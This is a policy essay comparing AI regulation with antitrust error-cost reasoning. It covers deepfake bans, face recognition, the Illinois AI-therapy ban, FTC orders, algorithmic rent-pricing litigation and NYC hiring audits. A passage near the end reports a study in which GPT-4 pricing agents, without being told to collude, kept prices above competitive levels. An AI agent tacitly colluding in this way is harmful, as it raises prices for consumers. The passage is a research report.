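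The definition of an intimate image excludes cartoons, pictures in which clothing covers the intimate parts, and nude figures who are not identifiable people. Adjusting the brightness of an existing nude photograph is allowed, but altering it to show more is not. Only the person has to look realistic, so a credible nude image of a politician on the moon would count. Virtual fitting rooms and medical images remain legal if the person consents or no intimate parts are visible, and doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent.

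The fines may deter large companies more than the small firms behind many undressing apps. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the Act caps fines for most companies at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies. An app maker with a turnover of €200,000 risks at most €14,000 under the Act. It could treat this as a business expense, so removing the app and prosecuting its makers will probably matter more.

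### Colorado's duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Like the new EU test, this standard would have required someone to judge each company's precautions. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it passed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the duty of care with disclosure and appeal rights.

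The replacement leaves much of the work of finding errors to the people affected. An applicant who learns that software helped reject her can appeal, and may be able to show that it misread her employment history. An appeal does little about a pattern of discrimination. General discrimination law still covers such patterns, but someone has to collect the figures needed to show them.

Colorado dropped the duty of care before it had applied to anyone, so legislators had no record of which companies had been careless, how many people the law had protected or what compliance had cost. They had to choose based on predictions, as the Supreme Court largely did in *Leegin*, although the Court could also look back on 96 years of a ban.

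### Police face recognition in Virginia and New Orleans

In July 2021, Virginia nearly banned local police from using face recognition, with a new law that required the legislature's express permission for each use. A year later the state allowed the technology for a list of purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a crime victim. The software had to have a true positive rate of at least 98 per cent in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for an arrest or search warrant, or use the software to follow people in public in real time.

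The accuracy requirement is a simple proxy of the kind Wickelgren describes. Laboratory tests often use clear photographs, while police may have a blurred picture from a shop camera. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of two million photographs will return about 20 innocent people. The warrant rule reduces this danger because officers need other evidence.

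New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime and with the police short of officers, the city council allowed it for investigating violent crimes, with a supervisor's approval. The rise in crime and the shortage of officers made a correct match more valuable, but they didn't show that the software had become more accurate. In the error-cost calculation, they raise *G*, the benefit of a harmless use, and don't change the error rates.

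The police went further than these conditions allowed. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had received automatic alerts for about two years from a private camera network that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The city's rules allowed searches for particular suspects but not continuous scanning. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. A flat ban would have made the violation more obvious but would not have revealed it sooner, because officers were not reporting the alerts as the rules required.

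### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Companies may not offer therapy through AI in the state, and licensed therapists may not let AI treat clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and similar support, and for notes on recorded sessions if the client consents. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

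Legislators had reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people, but also some evidence of benefits. In a randomised trial of 210 people, published by Dartmouth College researchers in March 2025, symptoms of depression fell much more among users of a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. The result suggests that some therapy chatbots are useful, though it does not show that they are safe without supervision, because human staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. Under the Illinois law, a company could not offer even a well-tested chatbot as therapy.

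The EU has so far left the same practice to case-by-case review. When one member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk AI, the European Commission answered that those sold as medical devices already have to meet strict requirements, and that the most harmful ones may break the bans on manipulation and exploitation. It decided to monitor the others. Lonely users may confide in a chatbot sold for general "wellbeing" just as much as in one sold for therapy. Yet the wellbeing chatbot may escape both approaches, because the Illinois ban depends on whether the company offers therapy and the European rules for medical devices depend on the product's intended purpose.

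### Two cases at the FTC

US federal law has no list of banned AI practices like the one in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The FTC can act case by case against companies' unfair or deceptive conduct. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. In one five-day period, it raised more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 shops across the country. Staff followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

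In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, while disputing the allegations. The FTC had good evidence of harm, but its order came 11 years after Rite Aid first used the technology and three years after it stopped, and it applied to one company. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether such systems are generally unfair. Rite Aid closed its remaining shops in 2025, so the ban no longer restrains any retailer. Other chains could still learn from the complaint that the FTC expected precautions such as accuracy testing and staff training.

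Rytr sold a writing assistant that could, among other things, produce customer reviews from a few keywords. In 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained invented details and that some subscribers had generated thousands of them. That December it gave final approval to an order banning the company from offering any service for writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the case, partly because the tool also had honest uses.

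The FTC withdrew the order in December 2025. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and it concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the law. It had no new study of how people used the tool. Its membership had changed, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, had become chairman. The Supreme Court returned to case-by-case review of dealer territories in 1977 after a similar change of personnel, but that reversal took ten years instead of one.

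### Comparing the changes with antitrust

| Practice | Change | Time taken | Who decided | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes, EU | Review under other laws to ban | 11 months from the Grok investigation | Legislature | Reported abuse and victims' rights |
| AI in important decisions, Colorado | Duty of care to disclosure and appeal | 24 months | Legislature | Predicted effects |
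| Local police face recognition, Virginia | Near-ban to conditional use | 12 months | Legislature | Uses in investigations, with limits on accuracy |
| Police face recognition, New Orleans | Ban to conditional use | 19 months | City council | Violent crime and police shortages |
| AI therapy, Illinois | General law to ban | No earlier specific rule | Legislature | Reports of dangerous advice |
| Rytr's review writer | Order against one firm withdrawn | 12 months | Agency | New reading of the complaint |

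The four restrictions that American authorities loosened had lasted between 12 and 24 months, with a median of about 15. The broad antitrust bans that the Supreme Court later overturned or narrowed had lasted a median of 29 years. Part of this difference arises because nearly all laws written specifically for AI are less than ten years old, too new to have lasted 29 years before being reversed. The table includes only restrictions that were changed, so it doesn't show how often lawmakers reverse themselves.

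Legislatures can nevertheless move faster than courts. The Supreme Court had to wait for a suitable lawsuit to reconsider a precedent, while Spain needed only a bill already under negotiation. This speed helped the victims of undressing apps, but it also let Colorado replace its law without learning how it worked.

AI rules have moved in both directions, whereas most changes in antitrust after 1977 were towards review. In 2025 and 2026 Illinois and the EU adopted new bans while Colorado and the FTC relaxed their rules. Lawmakers may be judging each practice separately, since undressing apps and hiring software differ in almost every respect that matters to the error-cost calculation, but politics could also explain the pattern, because different governments made these decisions and the Rytr reversal followed an election. Stronger evidence would be one government, with the same people in office,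 moving some practices towards a ban and others towards review. The EU came close in July 2026, when the same Regulation added a ban and postponed the high-risk rules, although it justified the postponement by late preparations and not by evidence that the systems were safer than expected.

The authorities based these decisions mostly on reports of harm, expected benefits and readings of the law. None relied on a series of decided cases showing what share of uses did harm, which is the experience American courts are supposed to have before they apply a per se rule. The lack of such evidence matters a great deal for AI therapy but hardly at all for intimate deepfakes, because almost every use of them is harmful. Illinois's ban on AI therapy will make the evidence harder to collect there. Researchers can still compare Illinois with states that permit the same products, as economists compared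 states with and without minimum resale prices, if someone records how patients fare in both.

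## Pricing algorithms under antitrust law and new statutes

Antitrust courts and AI legislators are both trying to classify the software that landlords, hotels and petrol stations use to set prices. Rivals often buy it from the same company. If they have agreed to follow its prices, they come under the long-standing ban on price-fixing, but if each has simply bought advice, they have probably done nothing wrong. American judges have applied the per se rule to such software in one case, the rule of reason in another and neither in a third. Several cities and states have passed their own laws.

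### How shared pricing software works

The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software priced more than four million American apartments by the end of 2022. *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, sets out the tenants' allegations. A landlord gives RealPage private data on its rents and vacancies. The program combines this with data from competing landlords and every day recommends a rent for each apartment, which the landlord can accept or override. According to the tenants, landlords accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations, partly because RealPage's advisers checked their decisions daily and asked them to justify overrides.

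A landlord who raises rents alone usually loses tenants to cheaper buildings nearby. That risk is smaller if ten landlords follow the same program and each expects the others to do so, even if they never speak. One could still fill its building by undercutting the others, which may be why RealPage watched overrides so closely.

Software can also weaken competition without any pooled data. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) tests a one-click setting in pricing software that copies a rival's latest price, which vendors call price matching. A seller gains few customers by cutting prices if its rival matches every cut at once. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) models firms that each use a separate program, which learns by trial and error from the firm's profits and public prices. Prices can settle above the competitive level even though the programs start with no information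 and never communicate. American law generally allows this because the firms have made no agreement.

The same software can help tenants. Suppose demand falls and an apartment stands empty at $1,500 a month. A manager who reviews rents every quarter may take two months to lower the rent to $1,400, while a program might do so within a week. The landlord loses less rent, and a tenant gets the apartment seven weeks sooner.

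### Why judges chose different categories

In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies, and the federal courts combined the cases in Tennessee. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the main case proceed but dismissed a separate complaint about student housing. He illustrated the legal problem with the example of a fisherman who supplies five fish markets. Each market's contract with the fisherman is an agreement between a customer and a supplier, and courts judge such agreements under the rule of reason. The per se rule can apply only if the markets also have an understanding with one another, for example to sell his trout at 5 per cent above the market price.

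Crenshaw found that the tenants had plausibly alleged such an understanding among the landlords, but he chose the rule of reason, partly because the landlords could reject a recommendation and so had not completely handed over their pricing.

Judge Robert Lasnik disagreed in December 2024, in a case in Washington state against Yardi, another software company. According to Morgan Lewis' *US district court denies motion to dismiss algorithmic pricing antitrust claims* (2024), the tenants alleged that ten landlords had agreed to share private data with Yardi to raise rents. Lasnik held that this would be a per se violation. Holland & Knight (2024) describe his ruling as a departure from all earlier ones on pricing algorithms. As alleged, Yardi had in effect invited the landlords to price together, and they had accepted by signing up and handing over their data.

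Neither judge had evidence on what the software did to rents. They disagreed about whether agreeing to start from the same recommended price counts as price fixing. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025), the federal antitrust agencies sided with Lasnik's view, arguing that a shared starting price can be illegal even if competitors end up charging different amounts.

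An economic experiment suggests that the right to override matters. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants competed in pairs and could use a program that began by colluding. The price stayed at the monopoly level of 4 when both players let the program set their prices, but averaged about 2.5 when both used it only for recommendations. If the tenants are right, RealPage's clients were somewhere between these two cases, because they had to defend each override to an adviser. The experiment also gives some support to those who doubt that software is the main danger. Many participants declined to use the program, and once participants had gained experience, prices were highest among pairs who had no program.

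### Yardi in two courts

Both judges had to assume that the tenants' allegations were true. A California state court examined evidence in another case against Yardi, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*. It limited the first exchange of evidence to how the software used clients' data, as *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) records. Yardi's evidence contradicted the claim that the software shared private rents among landlords, and in October 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. Inside Class Actions' *California court rejects first algorithmic price fixing case to reach summary judgment* (2025) notes that no earlier lawsuit over algorithmic price-fixing had reached this stage.

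Yardi was less successful in Washington. In October 2026 the federal judge largely refused to end the three-year-old case and let the tenants seek evidence from the landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. Even under the per se rule, the tenants have to prove that the landlords agreed.

The California court's approach could save a good deal of money in other cases. An engineer can determine whether a program uses rivals' private data by examining its code and the data it receives. A court that settles this question first may not need to study the market.

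### Hotels that fell outside both categories

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group* concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same company's pricing software. Hotel guests argued that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices and that the court should at least examine them under the rule of reason. The guests had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software, and they did not allege that it passed one hotel's private data to another.

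In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused. It wrote in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw) that a court must find a restraint of trade before it can ask whether the restraint is reasonable. A hotel that buys advice is still free to undercut its neighbours and has good reason to do so. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might then all charge more for a late check-out without competing any less.

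The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the price-fixing case against Las Vegas hotels in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger enforcement, had asked for the rehearing. It objects in *AAI asks en banc Ninth Circuit to reconsider panels algorithmic collusion opinion* that the ruling creates a kind of agreement exempt even from review under the rule of reason.

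This objection is fair where software raises prices without any agreement between its users, because the evidence of harm never reaches a judge and every such case becomes a false acquittal. But the judges wrote in their ruling that their analysis might change if the software shared competitors' confidential information, and that rivals who agreed to follow its advice would still be liable. They also left open whether a firm may give an outside company binding control over its prices. The ruling therefore doesn't stop the tenants in Washington from continuing their case against Yardi, since they allege both an agreement and an exchange of private data.

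| Case | Did the software pool rivals' private data? | Treatment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage, Tennessee | Alleged | Rule of reason | Settled |
| Yardi, Washington | Alleged, but Yardi denies it | Per se rule | Parties still gathering evidence |
| Yardi, California | Yardi's evidence contradicted the claim | Claim failed on the facts | Judgment for Yardi and the landlords |
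| Cendyn, Nevada | Not alleged | Neither, because there was no restraint | Dismissal final |

### Settlements instead of a ruling

The Tennessee court never decided whether RealPage's software had harmed competition. It published its approval of settlements worth almost $360 million on 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A trial of the District of Columbia's case might produce a verdict, but the judge has cancelled the March 2027 date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

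The federal government also settled with RealPage. It had sued the company in North Carolina, alleging an unlawful exchange of information and a monopoly in pricing software. The Justice Department argued that other vendors could not compete with RealPage's store of landlords' data unless they collected such data too. If so, pooling the data also harmed companies that wanted to sell a safer product.

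The proposed judgment of 24 November 2025 works much like a detailed ban on one company. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and it may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for such information, ProPublica reports. The company pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing. Landlords in the same case have settled separately, including LivCor, which agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

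The age limit is a proxy that an inspector can easily check. A program can use year-old rents to learn how tenants generally respond to prices, but it can't reliably predict from them what the building across the road will charge next week.

### Laws that did not wait for the courts

San Francisco passed the first city ban on rent-setting software in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and other cities followed. The San Francisco ordinance forbids selling or using software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave apartments empty. The ban applies even if the landlords made no agreement and rents did not rise. The ordinance still allows reports that give average rents but don't recommend rents.

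New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them by computer and recommending rents or other lease terms. The law forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly follow these recommendations, and forbids others to use such software to help landlords avoid competing.

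California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry but forbids less. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces somebody into adopting the algorithm's recommendation. The coercion rule is more important, because such conspiracies were largely illegal already and coercion doesn't require an agreement between competitors. A court will have to decide whether an adviser coerces a client by demanding a reason each time the client overrides a recommendation.

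AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour by the defendants. RealPage and the landlords had asked Crenshaw to impose that requirement under federal law, and he refused because tenants rarely have such facts before they see the defendants' documents.

| Rule | Recent private rents from rivals | Private rents over a year old | Public rents only |
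|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| New York | Banned | Banned | Disputed |
| California, AB 325 | Illegal with conspiracy or coercion | Same | Same |
| Proposed federal judgment, RealPage only | Banned | Allowed for training | Allowed |

RealPage could therefore comply fully with the federal settlement and still sell a product that landlords in New York may not use.

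RealPage has challenged two of these laws on First Amendment free-speech grounds. It sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025 and New York that November, arguing that a recommended rent is lawful advice. The argument is weakest where the software reveals something about rivals' private plans, because competitors have never had a free-speech right to fix prices. It is stronger against New York's law, which RealPage says covers advice based entirely on public information. A consultant who reads public rental advertisements and suggests a rent would seem to be doing nothing wrong.

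### What happens to prices

The clearest evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations when both adopted the software. Prices did not change where a station had no local competitor.

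If the software had only helped stations respond to demand, a station with no nearby competitors should have earned more too. The difference suggests that the extra profit came from weaker competition. The 28 per cent increase applies to the margin, not the whole price, so the effect on drivers is smaller than the percentage implies. If a station keeps 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds a little over 2 cents.

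The main study of American rents, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, covers 2005 to 2019. According to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), they collected the dates on which buildings adopted pricing software and compared later rent changes in those buildings with rent changes in buildings that had not adopted it. Buildings with the software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad ones, so it helped landlords respond to demand. But rents also rose where more of the competing buildings used it. Calder-Wang and Kim found that coordinated pricing explained the data better than independent pricing, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to an apartment's rent.

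Other estimates are higher. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the extra cost at about $70 a month for apartments priced with such software. In the dismissed student housing case, the plaintiffs estimated an overcharge of 10.9 per cent, but their analysis covered only one month in four cities.

The Tennessee settlements look small even against the lowest estimate. Their $360 million comes to $90 for each of four million apartments, which is less than four months of the increase that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated. Tenants who qualify may receive more, because not all of those apartments belonged to the companies that settled, but the tenants' lawyers will take a share.

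Language models may produce the same effect without pricing software. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents' instructions told them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. GPT-4 is now out of date, and newer models may behave differently. The rent bans would not cover such agents if each landlord ran its own on public data, and AB 325 would still require a conspiracy or coercion.

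### Applying the loss formulas

None of these studies estimates *p*, the share of uses that are harmful, or *H*, the harm from each. The rent study gives an average over all the apartments, which is roughly *pH*, the two multiplied together. An average of $25 a month could mean that every landlord charges $25 too much, or that half charge $50 too much and the rest charge a fair rent. The difference doesn't matter much for the choice of rule, because *pH* is also the loss from permitting the practice, here $300 per apartment per year.

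*G*, the benefit of a harmless use, remains a guess. Under a ban on pooling private data, landlords could still use software with public rents and their own records, so they would lose only the benefit that the pooled data add. *B* is the average of that lost benefit, in dollars per apartment per year. The error rates are guesses too. We can't infer them from the opposite outcomes for Yardi, because nobody knows yet which court was right.

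Suppose that reviewers clear 30 per cent of harmful uses and stop 10 per cent of harmless ones, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that litigation costs $50 million, or $12.50 for each of four million apartments. The yearly losses per apartment are:

- $300 if the law permits pooling;
- *B* under a ban;
- 0.3 × 300 + 0.1*B* + 12.5 = 102.5 + 0.1*B* under review.

The ban costs least if *B* is below about $114 a year, or $9.50 a month. Permission costs least only if *B* is above $1,975. Replacing the $25 monthly increase with the White House estimate of $70 raises the limit for the ban to about $294. If pooled data cause only half of the $25 increase, and the other half would continue with public data, the limit falls to about $64.

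The result also depends on counting the higher rent as a loss. Suppose rents in a building of 100 apartments rise by $25 a month, and two tenants who each valued their home at $12.50 a month more than the old rent move out. If the old rent just covered the landlord's costs, Easterbrook's method, which ignores transfers such as the extra rent the remaining tenants pay, gives a loss of $25 a month for the whole building. That is $3 per apartment per year, too little to justify any review. But antitrust law already counts overpayment as a harm, since it sets damages for price-fixing at three times what the victims overpaid.

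The evidence therefore supports a narrow ban on using rivals' recent private data to recommend prices, provided that the data bring little benefit. They probably don't, since Yardi says its software works without competitors' confidential prices and RealPage has agreed to stop using recent ones. The case for banning software that uses only public data is much weaker. The German results are a good reason to review such software, but after *Cendyn*, federal courts in the western states can hardly do so unless its users have agreed to something.

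RealPage maintains that its private data lowered rents because the data include what tenants actually pay, which is usually less than the advertised price. The company repeated this argument when it settled, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025). Researchers can now test this claim. Once the software stops using recent private data, rents in the buildings RealPage serves should rise relative to others if the company is right and fall if the tenants are right.

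## Whether courts and regulators can tell harmful uses from harmless ones

The error rates in the pricing example were guesses, like those in the earlier calculations. The accuracy reviewers need depends on the practice. The figures here use the costs from the first error-cost example and assume that reviewers misjudge harmful and harmless uses equally often. If 30 per cent of uses are harmful, the next best choice is permission, and review is better if reviewers get fewer than 38 per cent of cases wrong. If 60 per cent are harmful, the next best choice is a ban, and reviewers have to get fewer than 19 per cent wrong. Reviewers who get 25 per cent of cases wrong are therefore accurate enough for the first practice but not for the second.

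### Why win rates do not reveal error rates

Court records can be very misleading about how often courts make mistakes. Imagine two courts that each publish 51 judgments, only one of them for the plaintiff. In the first court, plaintiffs filed 50 sound complaints and 50 unsound ones. The judges never make mistakes and the defendants know it, so the defendants settled 49 of the sound complaints. In the second court, plaintiffs filed 51 sound complaints and the judges wrongly dismissed 50 of them. The published records are identical, although the first court made no mistakes and the second got 98 per cent of its cases wrong. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to know which practices really did harm, which is the very question the courts were supposed to decide.

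Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, review the research on this problem, which began with a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. In Priest and Klein's model, both sides estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and each makes some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

*x* − *y* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *x* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *y* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages at stake. If a trial over $1 million would cost $200,000 more than a settlement, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. In a close case, the plaintiff might put the chance at 50 per cent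 and the defendant at 16 per cent, so they go to trial. The same amount of disagreement about the facts might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent in a weak case, so they settle.

Close cases therefore make up a larger share of trials than of all disputes, and even excellent judges will make mistakes in them more often than they would if they decided every dispute. Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had the same amount at stake, and fewer if the defendant had more to lose. An antitrust defendant often has more to lose, because one defeat can force it to give up a practice everywhere and can attract more lawsuits. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for the 50 per cent prediction and partial support for the prediction about unequal stakes. They think Priest and Klein went too far in claiming that nobody can infer anything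 about the law from win rates. A large change in the win rate may show that courts have become stricter, for example, but not whether the stricter rulings are correct.

### Outcomes in 897 antitrust cases

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, has counted how federal courts resolved rule-of-reason cases. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier 2009) updated his 1999 study, *The Real Rule of Reason*, and *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley 2025) added a count up to 2021.

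| Period | Final judgments | Plaintiff showed no harm to competition | Court weighed harms against benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 cases (4%) |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 cases (2%) |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | 98% | 1 case (0.6%) |

Defendants won 221 of the 222 cases in the middle period. The federal government won the other case, overturning rules that stopped Visa and MasterCard member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

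These figures show at least that courts rarely weigh harm against benefit. In 66 of the 215 cases that failed at the first step between 1999 and 2009, the court found that the defendant lacked market power, without discussing effects. This resembles the first of Easterbrook's filters, so the accuracy of such rulings depends on how well market power predicts harm. Carrier describes most of the weighing that courts did as cursory. One of the five cases was *California Dental*, which the Supreme Court had sent back to the appeals court. The appeals court ruled for the dentists in 2000, partly because the FTC had never measured any rise in prices or fall in output.

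Carrier and Lemley believe that courts dismiss too many sound antitrust complaints. They argue that judges find economic evidence difficult and so rely on shortcuts, such as narrow tests for defining a market, whose economic assumptions are often wrong or debatable. A defender of the courts could answer that the prospect of triple damages attracts weak complaints, which courts can dismiss cheaply at the first step.

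The counts cannot resolve this disagreement because they include only judges' final judgments. They omit cases in which a judge refuses to dismiss the complaint and the defendant then settles. A count by Carrier's method would leave out the RealPage settlements in Tennessee, for example.

Courts issued about 23 judgments a year in the first period and 15 in the last, even though the rule of reason covered more practices by then. Plaintiffs may have stopped bringing cases they expected to lose. If courts had become too strict with plaintiffs, some of those unfiled cases would have been sound, but neither the win rate nor a list of judicial mistakes would include them.

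### Economics courses for judges

Another approach is to look for signs that judges misunderstood the evidence. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They called a decision complex if it contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert report". They also checked whether the judge had attended a basic economics course at George Mason University's Law and Economics Center. They measured quality mainly by whether anyone appealed, reasoning that a party with its own economists will pay for an appeal only if it thinks the judge made a mistake.

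| Decisions | Number | Appealed | Reversed, out of those appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| By judges with the training | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| By judges without it | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

The raw gap in appeal rates between complex and simple decisions overstates the effect of complexity, because the sample includes 73 decisions by the FTC's in-house judges. Most of these were complex, and parties appealed 92 per cent of them to the commission itself. After Baye and Wright allowed for the type of case, the plaintiff and the court, complex decisions were still about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an appeal. Some of the remaining gap may exist because parties hire experts and file appeals more readily when a lot of money is at stake.

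Training seemed to reduce the appeal rate in simple cases by about 11 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference in complex cases, where judges presumably need the most help. Even the result for simple cases is fairly weak, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level when all the controls are included. The low reversal rate for trained judges is even weaker evidence, since it is based on about three reversals in 22 appeals. Experience of earlier antitrust cases had no significant effect.

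*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that fewer appeals mean better decisions. It studied the same centre's main course, which Henry Manne founded in 1976 with money largely from business and conservative foundations. Almost half of all federal judges attended. Because places went to whoever applied first, the organisers could not pick sympathetic judges. After the course, judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. An earlier working paper by Ash and colleagues also reported that attendees favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, though the abstract of a 2024 version omits this.

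By the late 1990s, about half of appeals court cases had at least one graduate of the course on the panel, according to Ash and colleagues. A plaintiff who lost before a trained judge may therefore have seen little point in appealing to judges who had taken the same course. If so, the lower appeal rate reflects agreement among judges rather than the accuracy of their rulings.

Baye and Wright's finding on complex cases is more useful to an AI regulator, because it does not depend on whether the course had a political slant. In those cases, a few weeks of basic instruction did not seem to help judges choose between rival experts. None of the judges in the sample had appointed their own expert. In a survey Baye and Wright cite, only 24 per cent of 42 antitrust economists thought judges usually understood the economic issues in a case.

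### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on AI hiring tools requires much less of officials than the rule of reason does. They only have to check whether an employer had its tool audited within the past year, published a summary of the audit and notified applicants.

*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used the tools the law covers. An employer whose audit turned out badly could also decide that the law did not apply to it and publish nothing.

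The state Comptroller's later audit is more informative, because it rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one possible violation, and the auditors found 17 more. If all 18 were real, the city missed 94 per cent of them. Even if half of the auditors' findings were false alarms, it missed almost nine out of ten. The 32 companies may not be typical of other employers, but there are few direct comparisons of this kind in AI law.

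The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city kept incomplete records and reviewed the published audits inadequately. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. In August 2026 the Comptroller published another report, on the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that officials were relying on agencies to declare their own tools. The city responded that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which could mean better reporting or more AI.

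Even with perfect enforcement, the city would not know which tools do harm. The required impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, even though it would be useless for hiring. A low ratio may come from bias or from real differences in qualifications, and the law requires nothing further of an employer whose tool has a low ratio.

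The audits also leave many choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how auditors get access to the tool, or how they interpret what they find. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men at one company, and the reverse at another company of the same size. If the auditor pools the data, both groups have a selection rate of 30 per cent and the ratio is 1, which hides the disparity at each company.

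In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits published under the law and raised concerns about the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the groups the audits cover. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in stricter requirements, but they also had more experience than most in applying the existing ones.

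### Testing software is easier than testing a market

A regulator can easily rerun a hiring tool under different conditions, whereas antitrust judges could never rerun the American bicycle market without Schwinn's exclusive territories. For example, the regulator could submit each of 1,000 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Suppose the tool gives the same answer both times for 910 CVs, selects only the man for 60 and only the woman for 30. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 such tests. The employer discussed earlier, with 100 real applicants, could not establish nearly as much after a year.

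Software can also keep records that help reviewers after the event. The FTC would have struggled to count Rite Aid's face recognition alerts so precisely from employees' memories. But records of a program's recommendations do not show what a manager would have decided without it.

A test also goes out of date when the software changes. New York accepts an audit for a year, so if a vendor updates its tool every month, an employer could be relying on an audit that is 12 updates old. The regulator could repeat the CV test after each update at little extra cost, if it had access to the new version.

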